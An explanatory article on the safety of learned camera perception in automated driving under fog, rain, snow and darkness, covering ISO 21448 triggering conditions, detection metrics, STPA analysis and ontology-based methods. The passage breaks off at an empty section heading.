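# Safety analysis of learned camera perception in automated driving under fog, rain, snow and darkness

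## Learned camera perception and the safety problem it poses

Many cars that can steer or brake for themselves have a camera behind the windscreen and a neural network that uses its images to locate other vehicles, pedestrians and the road surface. Engineers train the network on labelled images rather than programming it with rules for recognising a car, and its accuracy depends heavily on the conditions in which it works. Fog, rain, snow and darkness degrade the images and usually the accuracy too. Safety analysis of learned camera perception means finding out when the network performs badly, what harm could follow and what to do about it.

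Suppose a car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) on a motorway in daytime fog, and a grey car is standing still in the same lane. The moving car has a front camera and a learned detector, a network that outputs boxes around objects. In clear air, the detector would output a box around the grey car from 150 m away, which leaves six seconds. In this fog, the first box comes at 50 m, which leaves two seconds, hardly enough for an emergency stop on a wet road. Yet the camera, cable and computer all work, the software has no coding error, and the network computes exactly what its designers built it to compute, so replacing every part with a new one would not prevent the late detection.

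Crashes of roughly this kind have happened. In March 2026 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), finished the first stage of an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which relies on cameras alone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, one of them fatal, and lists glare and airborne obscurants as conditions in which the cameras perform worse. In further crashes that the investigators found in Tesla's responses, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These crashes are only a parallel to the fog situation, because NHTSA alleges a defect in the function that should notice poor visibility and warn the driver, and it has not established that the cars were otherwise free of faults. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent in July, asks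 Tesla for the system's maximum detection distance in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. A perception component's detection range is the greatest distance at which it reliably reports a given object in given conditions.

### From image to planner

A camera image of 1920 by 1080 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, is a grid of about six million numbers, and the camera produces perhaps thirty images a second. The network passes these numbers through a long series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of contrast, and later layers to larger patterns such as a wheel or the outline of a car's rear.

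An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a position in the image, a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, which suits things without a neat outline, such as the road surface. Further software estimates distances, links the boxes from frame to frame and passes the planner a list of objects with positions and speeds. The planner chooses a path and a speed, and a controller turns these into steering and braking.

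Designers set a confidence threshold, say 0.5, and the software discards every box that scores below it so that the vehicle doesn't brake for shadows. Fog lowers contrast, so a grey car that would score 0.9 in clear air may score 0.3. The network has detected some trace of the car, but the software discards the box, and the planner receives the same input as it would on an empty road.

Training sets the weights. People draw boxes around the objects in a large collection of images. A program runs the network on a batch of these images, computes a single number (the loss) that measures how far the output is from the drawn boxes, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. Nobody has to write down what a car is, or how far away the network must detect one in fog. If only two images in a thousand show fog, they contribute almost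 nothing to the loss, so training can leave the network poor at detecting objects in fog even as its overall results improve.

Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) report in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* that learned systems can react unpredictably to new events and behave inconsistently on similar inputs. Fog can trigger both problems. A foggy image may resemble few of the images in the training set, and the system may draw a bounding box around an object in one frame but miss the object in the next, a thirtieth of a second later.

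Some cars have no separate perception component. Tesla's notes on version 15 of FSD, which appear in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), refer to an "end-to-end driving network", meaning one trained as a whole, from camera images to driving. Fog is no less of a problem for this design, but the network may have no point between perception and planning where an engineer could count missed cars.

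### Scoring a detector

Suppose a test set contains four cars, and the detector outputs four boxes labelled "car". In order of confidence, they surround a car (0.95), another car (0.90), a road sign (0.60) and a third car (0.40). The fourth car gets no box. A box counts as correct if it overlaps enough with a hand-drawn box around a car. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A common requirement is an IoU of at least 0.5.

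Recall is the share of the objects present that the network reports. Keeping every box gives a recall of three out of four, or 75%. A confidence threshold of 0.5 removes the third car's box, which lowers recall to 50%. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct. It is 75% without the threshold and 67% with it.

Average precision does not depend on a single threshold. It comes from going down the list and recording the precision at each correctly detected car: 1 out of 1, 2 out of 2, then 3 out of 4. The car without a box counts as zero, so the average precision for cars is the mean of 1, 1, 0.75 and 0, or about 69%. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean over all classes. If the only other class is pedestrians, with a score of 51%, mAP is 60%. Many benchmarks also average over stricter overlap requirements, which is one reason mAP figures from different benchmarks are not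 directly comparable.

The standard score for pixel labelling is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For example, an image has 100 pixels, of which 20 are car and 80 are road. The network labels 16 pixels as car, 12 of them correctly, and the other 84 as road. Because 24 pixels are car in the true labels, the predicted labels or both, the IoU for cars is 12/24, or 50%. The same calculation for road gives 76/88, or 86%. The mIoU is the mean of the two, 68%.

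These averages can't be used to predict what happens to the grey car. An mAP of 60% combines results for near and far cars and for clear and foggy images, whereas the fog situation depends on recall for stationary cars at each distance in fog of a given density. Even that recall is measured per image, and an encounter consists of many images. The camera in the example delivers about 120 frames between 150 m and 50 m. The danger is that the detector misses the car in all 120, since a single miss does little harm.

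### Faults and insufficiencies

The car industry's older safety standard, ISO 26262, first appeared in 2011. It covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers who follow it ask, for example, what happens if the camera cable works loose, a memory chip flips a bit, or a programming mistake corrupts the coordinates of a bounding box. They rate each resulting hazard by severity, controllability and exposure (how often the situation occurs in real driving), and the ratings together determine how strict the development process must be.

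This method is of little use in the fog situation, because no part departs from its design. ISO (2022) published a separate standard for such cases, ISO 21448, and explains in it that the ISO 26262 series assumes the intended functionality to be safe. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, or weaknesses of a system that has no fault. ISO considers SOTIF particularly relevant to functions that use machine learning.

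A functional insufficiency can lie in the specification or in technical performance, and an investigator cannot tell which from the crash scene. The specification is insufficient if it does not state how far away the detector must report a stationary car in fog. If it requires 120 m and the network manages only 50 m, the performance is insufficient. In either case, the fog is the triggering condition, which is the circumstance that activates the insufficiency.

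ISO distinguishes a neural network's failure to detect cars in fog from a systematic fault because the two need different countermeasures, though it concedes that the failure could be read as a systematic fault, since it is the same in every copy of the network. The distinction makes sense for neural networks. A programmer can remove an ordinary software fault by correcting the line that causes it, but no single line or weight is responsible for a missed car. Remedies for the network include training it on more foggy images, adding a second kind of sensor such as radar, and lowering the vehicle's speed.

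Both standards are under revision. The second edition of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026), has been a working draft since 3 July 2026, and the software part of the ISO 26262 series, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, is available as a draft of its third edition. ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, and UL 4600, on the safety of autonomous products, are also relevant to how a manufacturer argues that a learned component is safe enough.

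### Who watches the road, and under what conditions

How much a missed car matters depends on whether a driver is also watching the road. ISO 21448 uses the industry's scale of automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver still has to watch the road and react. From Level 3 upwards, the system also monitors the road. A Level 3 car still needs a person who can take over on request, while a Level 4 car must reach a safe state by itself. Levels 1 and 2 are classed as driver assistance, and Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is driver assistance despite its name, as Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) explains.

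At Level 2, both the detector and the driver have to miss the grey car before there is a crash. The probabilities of these two misses should not be multiplied as if they were independent, because fog also hides the car from the driver, and people who come to trust an assistant pay less attention. Digital Trends describes a crash in California in October 2026 in which a Tesla struck a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but they have not confirmed that it was active. ISO's examples of misuse include a driver who falls asleep while using a hands-free Level 2 system.

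Every system at Levels 1 to 4 also has a limited operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which it is designed to work, such as road type, speed, weather and light. ISO adds in a note that "designed" here means "specified", so the manufacturer declares the ODD and can include or exclude fog. If the ODD includes fog with 100 m of visibility, the system has to cope with the grey car. If it excludes such fog, the car or its driver has to recognise the fog and respond in time, and recognising it is itself a perception task.

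### One situation in three forms

Before engineers can analyse or test the fog situation they have to write it down, and a single form of description will not serve everyone. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, traced the conflict through the steps of ISO 26262. Experts who look for hazards need ordinary language, developers who write requirements need quantities with ranges, and testers need one exact value for each quantity, or nobody can repeat the test. They therefore proposed three levels of scenario, which they called functional, logical and concrete. The fog situation looks like this at each level, with illustrative values:

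| | Functional | Logical | Concrete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching car | drives along a motorway | 15 to 35 m/s at the start | 25 m/s |
| Obstacle | a car stands in the same lane | 150 to 400 m ahead at the start | 300 m |
| Obstacle's paint | grey | reflects 10 to 50% of light | 20% |
| Weather | fog | visibility 30 to 300 m | 100 m |
| Light | day | 1,000 to 20,000 lux | 5,000 lux |
| Road | straight, two lanes | lane width 3.5 to 3.75 m | 3.75 m |

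Menzel and colleagues allow a logical scenario to include probability distributions, correlations and numerical conditions as well as ranges. Here a distribution could record how often each density of fog occurs, and a condition could require the starting distance to exceed the visibility, so that the stationary car begins out of sight. Engineers also work from concrete scenarios to logical ones. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes recording a motorway drive, picking out the concrete scenarios in the data and assigning each to a logical scenario whose ranges contain its values.

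*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes scenarios that specify exact trajectories from those that are concrete only in their attributes. The scenario in the last column of the table is of the second kind. It fixes the car's initial speed but leaves open whether the car brakes, because the test should reveal that. To turn it into a test case, an engineer still has to add the expected behaviour, such as stopping short of the obstacle, and choose between a simulator and a test track.

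Each logical scenario with continuous ranges contains infinitely many concrete scenarios. Menzel and colleagues discuss ways to pick representative values, and note that the approach they cite has no method for determining meaningful test coverage.

### Known and unknown, hazardous and not

As Patel and colleagues explain, ISO 21448 sorts the scenarios in an ODD into four areas, according to whether the developers know of them and whether they can lead to hazardous behaviour. The aim is to reduce the risk in the two hazardous areas, known and unknown.

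Suppose a team has tested its detector on thousands of clear days but never in fog. Encountering a stationary car in fog is then an unknown hazardous situation, however often it occurs on real roads. A test drive in fog makes the situation known, which is progress, but the car is no safer. To make the situation non-hazardous as well, the team has to change something. The options in ISO 21448 include modifying the system, restricting its function and handing authority back to the driver.

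A single logical scenario can fall partly in one area and partly in another. The detector may have time to spare at 15 m/s with 280 m of visibility, but none at 30 m/s with 60 m. A team that has marked "stationary car in fog" as known may have explored only the easy combinations of speed and visibility in the table.

Engineers can test each known hazardous scenario and retest it after every change. They cannot list the unknown ones, so they set an acceptance criterion, such as a tolerable number of accidents per kilometre, and then a validation target, such as a set number of hours of driving without hazardous behaviour. They use the validation target to argue that the car meets the criterion. The residual risk, which is the risk left after all measures, depends on the probability and severity of harm, so one common scenario can contribute more to it than hundreds of rare ones. Discovering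 many new scenarios therefore does not prove that the area of unknown hazardous scenarios has become small.

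## What a triggering condition is

A team can know that a stationary car in fog is a hazardous scenario without knowing what makes it so. The cause might be the fog, the grey paint, the speed or some combination of them. ISO defines the triggering condition by its place in a chain of causes. In the fog situation, the chain looks like this:

| Link | Meaning | In the fog situation |
|---|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | a weakness of a fault-free system | the network cannot recognise a grey car at low contrast |
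| Triggering condition | a condition of the scenario that activates the weakness | fog with 100 m of visibility |
| Output insufficiency | a wrong or missing output from one component | no box between 120 m, the distance in the specification, and 50 m |
| Hazardous behaviour | what the whole vehicle then does | it continues towards the grey car at 25 m/s |
| Harm | injury to people | the collision injures the occupants |

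The missing output lasts 2.8 seconds, or 84 frames, but it need not lead to hazardous behaviour. A car travelling at 10 m/s would still have five seconds when the first box appeared, enough to stop comfortably. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which concerns a lidar detector, makes the general point that tracking, motion planning and fusion (combining data from several sensors) lie between a detector's output and the vehicle's behaviour. If a radar also reports the grey car, the missing box is dangerous only when the radar fails too. ISO calls this a multiple-point insufficiency, as opposed to a single-point one.

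In ISO's account, hazardous behaviour creates a hazard, which is a potential source of harm. A collision also requires an obstacle and a driver who fails to brake in time, which count as contributing factors. At Level 2, a second chain of events can run alongside the first. In ISO's example, a highway assistant has a camera that monitors the driver. One triggering condition makes the car follow a wrong path, and another keeps the camera from detecting that the driver is inattentive. The inattention is "indirect misuse" and not a triggering condition, because it cannot cause the system to behave hazardously. Switching the system on outside its ODD is direct misuse, which can be a triggering condition.

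A weakness is a functional insufficiency only if it contributes to hazardous behaviour or to a failure to deal with misuse. Until engineers establish that link, ISO lets them use the terms "potential" insufficiency and "potential" triggering condition. A detection range of 50 m is therefore not an insufficiency in itself, and it may never become one in a shuttle that never exceeds 10 m/s.

ISO (2019) used the term "triggering events" in the forerunner of the standard, and FAME's *Triggering condition* (2024), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated driving, still lists "initiating event" as a synonym. "Condition" suits weather better because an event happens at a point in time, whereas fog can thicken over several kilometres. The current definition allows for several conditions that develop gradually. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) uses the term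 more loosely, for any whole scenario that makes the system violate a safety constraint in simulation. A computer can easily check for such a violation, but the result doesn't show whether the fog or the paint caused it.

### Faults, ODD limits, corruptions and attacks

A triggering condition is part of the driving scenario, unlike a hardware fault, which is in the vehicle itself. A detector that loses range in fog recovers it when the fog clears, but dead pixels in the camera remain. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. It treats hardware, calibration and software defects as faults in the sense of ISO 26262, and links weather to the triggering conditions of ISO 21448. However, it follows common practice in perception research and uses the word "fault" for both, so a paper on sensor faults may well be about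 weather effects such as rain.

They also have a category for combinations, called synergistic faults. Suppose a cracked seal lets moisture into the camera housing, where it condenses on the lens on cold nights. The crack is a fault and the cold is a condition of the scenario, so a team that applies only one of the two standards could miss the problem.

A function rated as not safety-critical under ISO 26262 can still have a functional insufficiency. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) analysed a Level 2 function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. Perception software may activate the function when it misclassifies the road as meeting the requirements of the ODD. Because the driver remains responsible, they rated the function QM (quality management) under ISO 26262, meaning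 it is not safety-critical. Their ISO 21448 analysis still found a hazard that could cause severe injuries.

The manufacturer declares the ODD boundary, but engineers have to discover triggering conditions. Suppose the ODD excludes fog with less than 100 m of visibility. If the detector already misses grey cars at 150 m, the triggering condition lies inside the ODD and the declared limit does not protect against it. If the detector instead works down to 60 m, fog with visibility between 60 and 100 m is outside the ODD but is not a triggering condition.

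Image corruptions in a benchmark are different again, because a program adds blur, noise or artificial fog to a recorded image. Possenti and colleagues released a toolkit with 41 routines of this general type for cameras, with four levels of severity. A drop in recall at the third level points to a potential weakness, but the level does not specify visibility in metres, and a single image does not show the vehicle's speed or braking distance. Someone still has to show which real conditions produce similar images and what the vehicle would do in them.

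An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a network misread it. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a patch with such a pattern that makes a detector miss a stop sign, and calls the patch a triggering condition. ISO 21448, however, excludes cybersecurity threats, and a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers attacks on a vehicle's security. The network has this weakness whether or not anyone exploits it. If the same pattern appeared by chance on an advertisement, the network would miss the same sign without any attack.

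### Specification or performance

The two kinds of functional insufficiency differ in whether the car would still behave hazardously if the component met its specification perfectly. If it would, the specification is insufficient. Otherwise, the real component's performance is insufficient.

*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of a specification insufficiency. An automated car passes a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them. The specification doesn't mention that hidden areas may contain pedestrians, so the car drives too fast to stop in time. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in a hidden area. Replacing the network with hand-written rules would not help, because the gap is in the description of the environment. Nolte and colleagues therefore want engineers to distinguish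 the risks of an open world from those specific to machine learning. In a learned system the gap also affects the training data, so they derive a requirement that the data contain labelled hidden areas.

Training data can blur the distinction. To explain ISO/PAS 8800, the safety company UL gives the example of a network that misses an animal on the road because an insufficient specification left that kind of animal out of the training set. Abrecht and colleagues describe a network that fails to recognise an unfamiliar road sign, but this is a performance failure because the sign falls within the system's scope. Both networks lacked suitable training examples. The difference is whether the specification required the system to handle the object, and nobody can determine that by examining the network.

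### Snow, reflections and a grey coat

Snow can hide lane markings completely, and even a perfect detector of visible markings would then report none. If the specification requires only that the system detect visible markings, and does not state what the car should do when none are detected, the specification is at fault. A stricter specification might require the system to locate the lane from kerbs, posts and the tracks of other cars. If the network then reports no lane, or mistakes the edge of a ploughed strip for a marking, its performance is at fault. A team that retrains its network on snowy roads without rereading the specification may leave the actual fault uncorrected.

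On a wet road at night, a detector can mistake a headlight's reflection for a second vehicle. The output insufficiency is an extra bounding box, and the hazardous behaviour is unnecessary hard braking, perhaps with a lorry close behind. ISO gives a similar example, in which an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead. The triggering condition for the reflection error is the combination of darkness, water and headlights at a suitable angle, though the detector may cope with each of them separately. Raising the confidence threshold might remove the extra box, but it would also remove boxes around some faint real cars.

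A triggering condition can be a combination of conditions that are harmless separately. Suppose a detector with a confidence threshold of 0.5 gives a pedestrian in a red coat a score of 0.90 in clear air. Light fog lowers the score by 0.25, and a grey coat lowers it by 0.20. If the effects add up, the score is 0.65 with fog alone and 0.70 with the grey coat alone, but 0.45 with both, so the detector misses the pedestrian. A tester who varies one condition at a time would conclude that neither matters. Removing either one restores the detection, so the triggering condition is the combination, and it would be arbitrary to single out the fog.

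### A clear image that the network misreads

A network might fail to detect a white car in plain view 40 m ahead on a dry road at noon. Engineers might check the angle of the sun, the background and the car's shape, and find hundreds of similar images in which the network detects the car. Something in this image causes the miss, but the exact values of the six million numbers that make up the image are not a condition anybody can look for on a road. ISO's road-sign example has the same gap, because it describes the triggering condition as "the circumstance which leads to the misidentification" without identifying that circumstance.

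The main difficulty in applying the concept to learned perception is that the conditions people name may not match those in which the network fails. Training adjusts the network's internal features to lower the loss, and nothing forces those features to match the words people use for weather or clothing. Some foggy images do lead to errors, so fog deserves analysis, but the network may detect the car in most foggy images and miss it in a few clear ones. According to Abrecht and colleagues, people can neither formally analyse nor interpret most features of a deep network. They also warn that two networks with equal performance on their loss functions can have completely different insufficiencies. A list of one network's failures may therefore predict its successor's failures poorly.

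Further study will sometimes reveal a nameable cause for a failure that seemed to have none. For example, the missed cars may all turn out to stand in front of a pale wall under dappled shade. But a name for the cause is useful only if it also applies to other images that the network misreads, and a description detailed enough to fit one image may fit no others.

A better reply is that missing an object in a single frame does little harm, though some misses may persist the whole time the vehicle is approaching the object. Abrecht and colleagues add that intermittent detections make it harder for software to track objects. Their conceptual analysis contains no measurements, so it does not establish what share of dangerous failures has no identifiable cause.

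### Safety concerns

Abrecht and colleagues, who are engineers at Bosch, propose to look one step further back in the chain. They define a safety concern as a source of a functional insufficiency in a deep network, and describe fourteen of them in four groups:

| Group | Safety concerns |
|---|---|
| Open-world context | an ODD too complex to specify in full; data that cover it incompletely; changes in the world over time |
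| Data and data sets | leakage between training and test data; poor labels; bias; a mismatch between the data and the conditions of use |
| Characteristics of deep networks | side effects of design choices; unreliable estimates of uncertainty; brittleness; incomprehensibility |
| Analysis and evaluation | gaps between what developers intend, specify and build; average scores that ignore safety; unknown outputs in rare cases |

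The concerns about data and about the characteristics of deep networks are specific to deep learning. The other two groups apply to any component of an automated driving system.

In fog, the concern could be too few foggy training images. The resulting insufficiency is that the network cannot use the faint contrast that fog leaves.

The same missing box could have a different cause. The team may have trained the network on artificial fog that differs from real fog, or the people who labelled the foggy images may have overlooked distant cars, teaching the network to treat them as background. Recording more real fog would help if the artificial fog was the cause, but the labellers might overlook distant cars in the new recordings too.

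Abrecht and colleagues argue that treating output insufficiencies directly is not enough because, depending on the underlying concern, very different triggering conditions can cause the same wrong output and require different remedies. If a network misses a stop sign because of an adversarial patch, the team can train it on such patches or add another sensor. If the network misses the sign because it has never seen that design, the team needs new training images or a monitor that recognises unfamiliar input. Lowering the confidence threshold might restore the missed detection in either case, but it would not fix the underlying weakness.

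The definition fits the data group better than the evaluation group, because a poor test only lets an existing weakness in a network go unnoticed. Abrecht and colleagues acknowledge that concerns can overlap, and they expanded an earlier list of nine after feedback from engineers, so the fourteen are best read as a working checklist. For the white car at noon, brittleness explains why such misses occur, but it does not predict which image will cause the next one.

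ISO/PAS 8800 also extends the chain back to root causes, as UL explains. Its terms are still changing. The scope of the 2024 document lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements (ISO, 2024). On 7 October 2026, ISO registered a vocabulary project for a new ISO 8800 series, whose scope refers simply to "AI errors".

### What a finite list leaves out

A list of triggering conditions is made up of words for weather, light, roads and objects. Adding entries makes the list finer, but it doesn't help with failures that such words can't identify. How much these failures matter depends on exposure as well as failure rate. Suppose a fleet encounters 1,000 stationary vehicles in fog and 90,000 in clear daylight. If the detector misses 5% of those in fog and 0.1% of those in daylight, it misses 50 vehicles in fog and 90 in daylight, because the failure rate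 in daylight is fifty times lower but the exposure is ninety times higher. Eliminating the misses in fog would still leave the 90 in daylight, and if those have no nameable cause, no entry on the list would account for them.

The list is still worth making because engineers can search for a named condition, reproduce it on a test track and exclude it from the ODD. They can't do this when a failure's triggering condition is unidentified, but they can still count such failures if they also test in ordinary conditions where they expect no trouble. They can also add a sensor that is likely to fail in different situations.

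## How triggering conditions are found

Any team will quickly list fog as a triggering condition, but combinations and side effects that nobody on the team has come across are harder to identify. ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to look for triggering conditions, but it offers recommendations and no specific method, as Xing, Jia and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency*. Engineers have tried to fill this gap by reasoning backwards from a crash, combining the entries of structured lists, and searching recorded drives for failures that their list of triggering conditions does not explain.

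### Reasoning backwards from a crash

The engineer Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. Its premise is that a system enters a hazardous state only if a controller issues an unsafe command or fails to issue a necessary one (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020, *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*). A controller can be software or a person. The example below, which uses illustrative numbers, applies STPA to an automatic emergency braking function and the grey car standing in fog.

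Analysts first write down the losses they want to prevent, here the death or injury of people in either car. Next they name the hazards, which are vehicle states that lead to a loss in unfavourable circumstances. One hazard is that the car is approaching an obstacle in its lane and is already too close to stop before hitting it. Analysts leave fog and cameras out of this description so that it also covers causes nobody has thought of yet.

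The third step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of the commands each controller gives and the feedback it receives. The braking software commands the brakes, which slow the car. It uses data from perception and the speed sensor to maintain a model of the road ahead. The driver also controls the brakes and relies on the view through the windscreen.

The analysts then go through each command and ask how it could be unsafe. Guide words keep them from considering only the obvious case:

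| How the command can be unsafe | For the command "brake hard" |
|---|---|
| Missing | the software never brakes for the grey car |
| Given when it should not be | the software brakes for a reflection, with a lorry close behind |
| Too early or too late | the software starts to brake only 50 m from the grey car |
| Too short or too long | the software releases the brakes after a second because the box has disappeared |

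For each unsafe command, analysts look for causal scenarios, which are explanations of how a working controller could issue it. Suppose the software brakes too late for another car. Until then, the network may have output no box, or only boxes that scored below the confidence threshold. It may have output a good box in only one frame out of five, so the tracking software kept deleting the object. Perhaps a radar reported the car all along, but the fusion software discarded the echo because no camera box supported it. Fog could cause all of these scenarios, but each has a different remedy, and an entry such as "fog impairs detection" would hide those differences. A loose camera cable could also delay the braking. Becker and colleagues suggest running one STPA for both standards and passing scenarios of that kind to the ISO 26262 team.

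The last step is to turn a causal scenario into a requirement. The car travels at 25 m/s. If tracking, planning and the build-up of brake pressure take 1.4 seconds after the first box, the car covers 35 m before it brakes fully. At 4 m/s², a cautious figure for a wet road, it needs another 25²/(2 × 4) = 78 m to stop. Leaving a gap of 5 m in front of the grey car brings the total to 118 m, so the first box is required at a distance of at least 120 m, rounded up. With a first box at 50 m, full braking would begin 15 m from the grey car, and the collision would happen at about 22 m/s.

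The requirement could therefore be that, in daytime fog with 100 m of visibility, the perception system reports a stationary grey car in the lane from at least 120 m away, and in nine frames out of ten from then on. A test team can check whether the system meets this requirement. A camera may well be unable to meet it in such dense fog. The team would then need a radar or a lower speed, so it helps to know this before training another network.

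### The highway-chauffeur study

In a study for NHTSA, Becker and colleagues analysed a generic Level 3 system for motorway driving, covering only lane keeping and lane changes. They worked on paper, without simulation or road tests. They began with the known limits of the sensors and algorithms, then used STPA to look for more.

The study defined the circumstances that matter for each command. For a request that the driver take over, these are whether the driver is attentive, inattentive or in an unknown state, and whether the car is well within its ODD, approaching the limit or at the limit. Applying six guide words to the nine combinations gives 54 questions for this command alone. A standard algorithm for simplifying logical expressions then shortened the list of unsafe commands.

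The search for environmental causes covered 210 scenario variables from the forerunner of ISO 21448, an existing classification of operational design domains (ODDs) and the US database of fatal crashes. The analysis produced 59 potential triggering events from system limitations and 22 related to misuse.

Only ten of these concern the camera. Fog, rain, snow and darkness all fall under one entry, which is that the camera may perform worse when weather or low light reduces visibility. An appendix links this entry to the scenario variables. Some variables, such as fog, blowing snow or an unlit road, can cause the problem directly. Others, such as a motorcycle or a person in dark clothing, make the situation harder. A tester who pairs the two kinds will get cases like the pedestrian in a grey coat, whom the detector misses only in fog.

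The more original entries have little to do with the camera. Conditions may change so suddenly that the system reaches the limit of its ODD earlier than predicted. The system may also delay handing control to the driver because it predicts that conditions will improve, leaving too little time. Patchy fog could cause both. An engineer who examined only the detector would find neither, since the detector might perform as expected in each case. This is the best reason to use STPA for a perception problem, although STPA does little to explain why a network misses a particular car.

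The remedies in the study are far from testable requirements. One is that the camera should operate in all weather, including fog and snow, but acceptable performance is not defined. Another requires correct detection of lane lines above a certain light level but does not specify that level in lux. Omitting these details is reasonable for a generic system, but a manufacturer would have to work them out with a calculation like the one that gave 120 m.

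Becker and colleagues also had trouble deciding how detailed the entries should be. A general entry such as "The camera may not detect lane markings with low contrast" could be split almost endlessly into specific cases, such as raised road studs, short markings at roadworks, or a change from asphalt to concrete. They leave teams to choose whether to refine the entries during the analysis or later, when writing test scenarios.

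They state that their list is only an illustration, and the industry experts they interviewed thought it unlikely that anyone would identify every unknown hazardous scenario. STPA offers a partial check on completeness, because a reviewer can see whether the analysts have answered all 54 questions about the takeover request. No such check exists for the causal scenarios, which depend on what the analysts know. Crash records add to that knowledge, but they come from decades of mostly human driving, so they tend to show situations that people find hard. A network's failure to detect a white car at noon would hardly appear in them.

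### Combining a source, a stage and an effect

Using STPA, analysts identify the case where the network outputs no bounding box, and then they have to think of possible reasons. Xing and colleagues at Tongji University generate these reasons from an ontology, a structured vocabulary that defines concepts, their properties and the relations between them. Each entry combines a source in the surroundings, the stage of perception it affects, and the effect.

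Sources of triggering conditions are grouped by how the vehicle should deal with them. It has to perceive pedestrians, vehicles and kerbs, but it should ignore leaves and litter. Weather and light form a separate group because they alter how everything else looks. The stages of camera perception are receiving light, extracting features, labelling regions of the image, classifying objects and tracking them.

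Dense fog degrades the image at the first of these stages, and this affects the later stages. Other errors occur even when the image is good, for instance when a traffic sign hides a pedestrian's torso.

To produce entries, the analysts draw up a grid that pairs the properties of a source with the properties of a stage. In each cell they assume the worst case, such as an extremely dark surface, and mark how strongly it would harm the signal. They then rate the probability of that case and the severity of the error, each on a four-level scale. They also combine sources that affect each other. For example, rain can cover the road surface and the sun can shine on it, so one entry is a wet road that strongly reflects sunlight.

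The table's entries for fog, rain and darkness follow Xing and colleagues. The snow entry comes from Becker and colleagues and has been put into the same form.

| | Source | Affected stage | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | dense fog between camera and object | receiving light | low contrast, so the network misses the object |
| Rain | water droplets on the camera | receiving light | unstable recognition of a pedestrian |
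| Snow | snow on the lane markings | extracting features | no lane boundary in the output |
| Darkness | a street lamp behind a pedestrian at night | receiving light | strong backlight, which may hide the pedestrian |

Xing and colleagues tried the method on their own Level 3 road sweeper, which has a front camera and two lidars. They derived 87 triggering conditions from seven sources and tested 20 typical ones on a campus road. Fifteen made the sweeper behave unexpectedly. Two of these, both involving the lidar, led to near collisions in which the safety driver had to intervene. The sweeper also hesitated to brake for a pedestrian when there were droplets on the camera. The street lamp caused no unexpected behaviour, so it remains only a potential triggering condition for this vehicle.

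The most instructive failure occurred when fallen leaves covered part of the sweeper's camera. The camera no longer recognised a pedestrian, while the lidar detected the person as a stationary obstacle. The sweeper was designed to stop and wait for pedestrians but to steer around obstacles, so it tried to steer around someone who could have started walking at any moment. It had no effective way to detect that its camera was partly covered.

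The researchers picked the conditions and report one test case for each, so fifteen out of twenty is not a failure rate. The result also doesn't show how strong a condition has to be to cause a failure. The researchers acknowledge that someone still has to quantify words like "dense", and that many entries will be too rare or harmless to be worth testing.

The method can find only combinations of factors it already lists. The sweeper's seven sources included rain and illumination but not fog or snow, which were outside its ODD, so no combination could have produced an entry for either. The network is a greater obstacle. Xing and colleagues consider a theoretical analysis of recognition algorithms impractical, so they assume that a network fails when features such as texture, colour or shape are missing or distorted. The white car in plain view at noon has all its features, so it would not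 get an entry.

They claim that their method identifies triggering conditions more completely than expertise and experience do, but they did not test this. They could have collected failures from recorded drives and counted how many the 87 entries covered. A reviewer can confirm that the analysts filled in every cell of the grid, but cannot tell from the grid whether a source is missing.

Long lists of triggering conditions also need organizing before testing. Zhijing Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Systematization and Identification of Triggering Conditions*, describe this as a preliminary step towards efficient testing. For instance, if thirty conditions all act by lowering contrast, a team could test five of them at several strengths instead of all thirty at one strength. That saves effort only if the network reacts to all thirty in much the same way, which the team would have to check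 on a sample.

### Searching recorded drives for surprises

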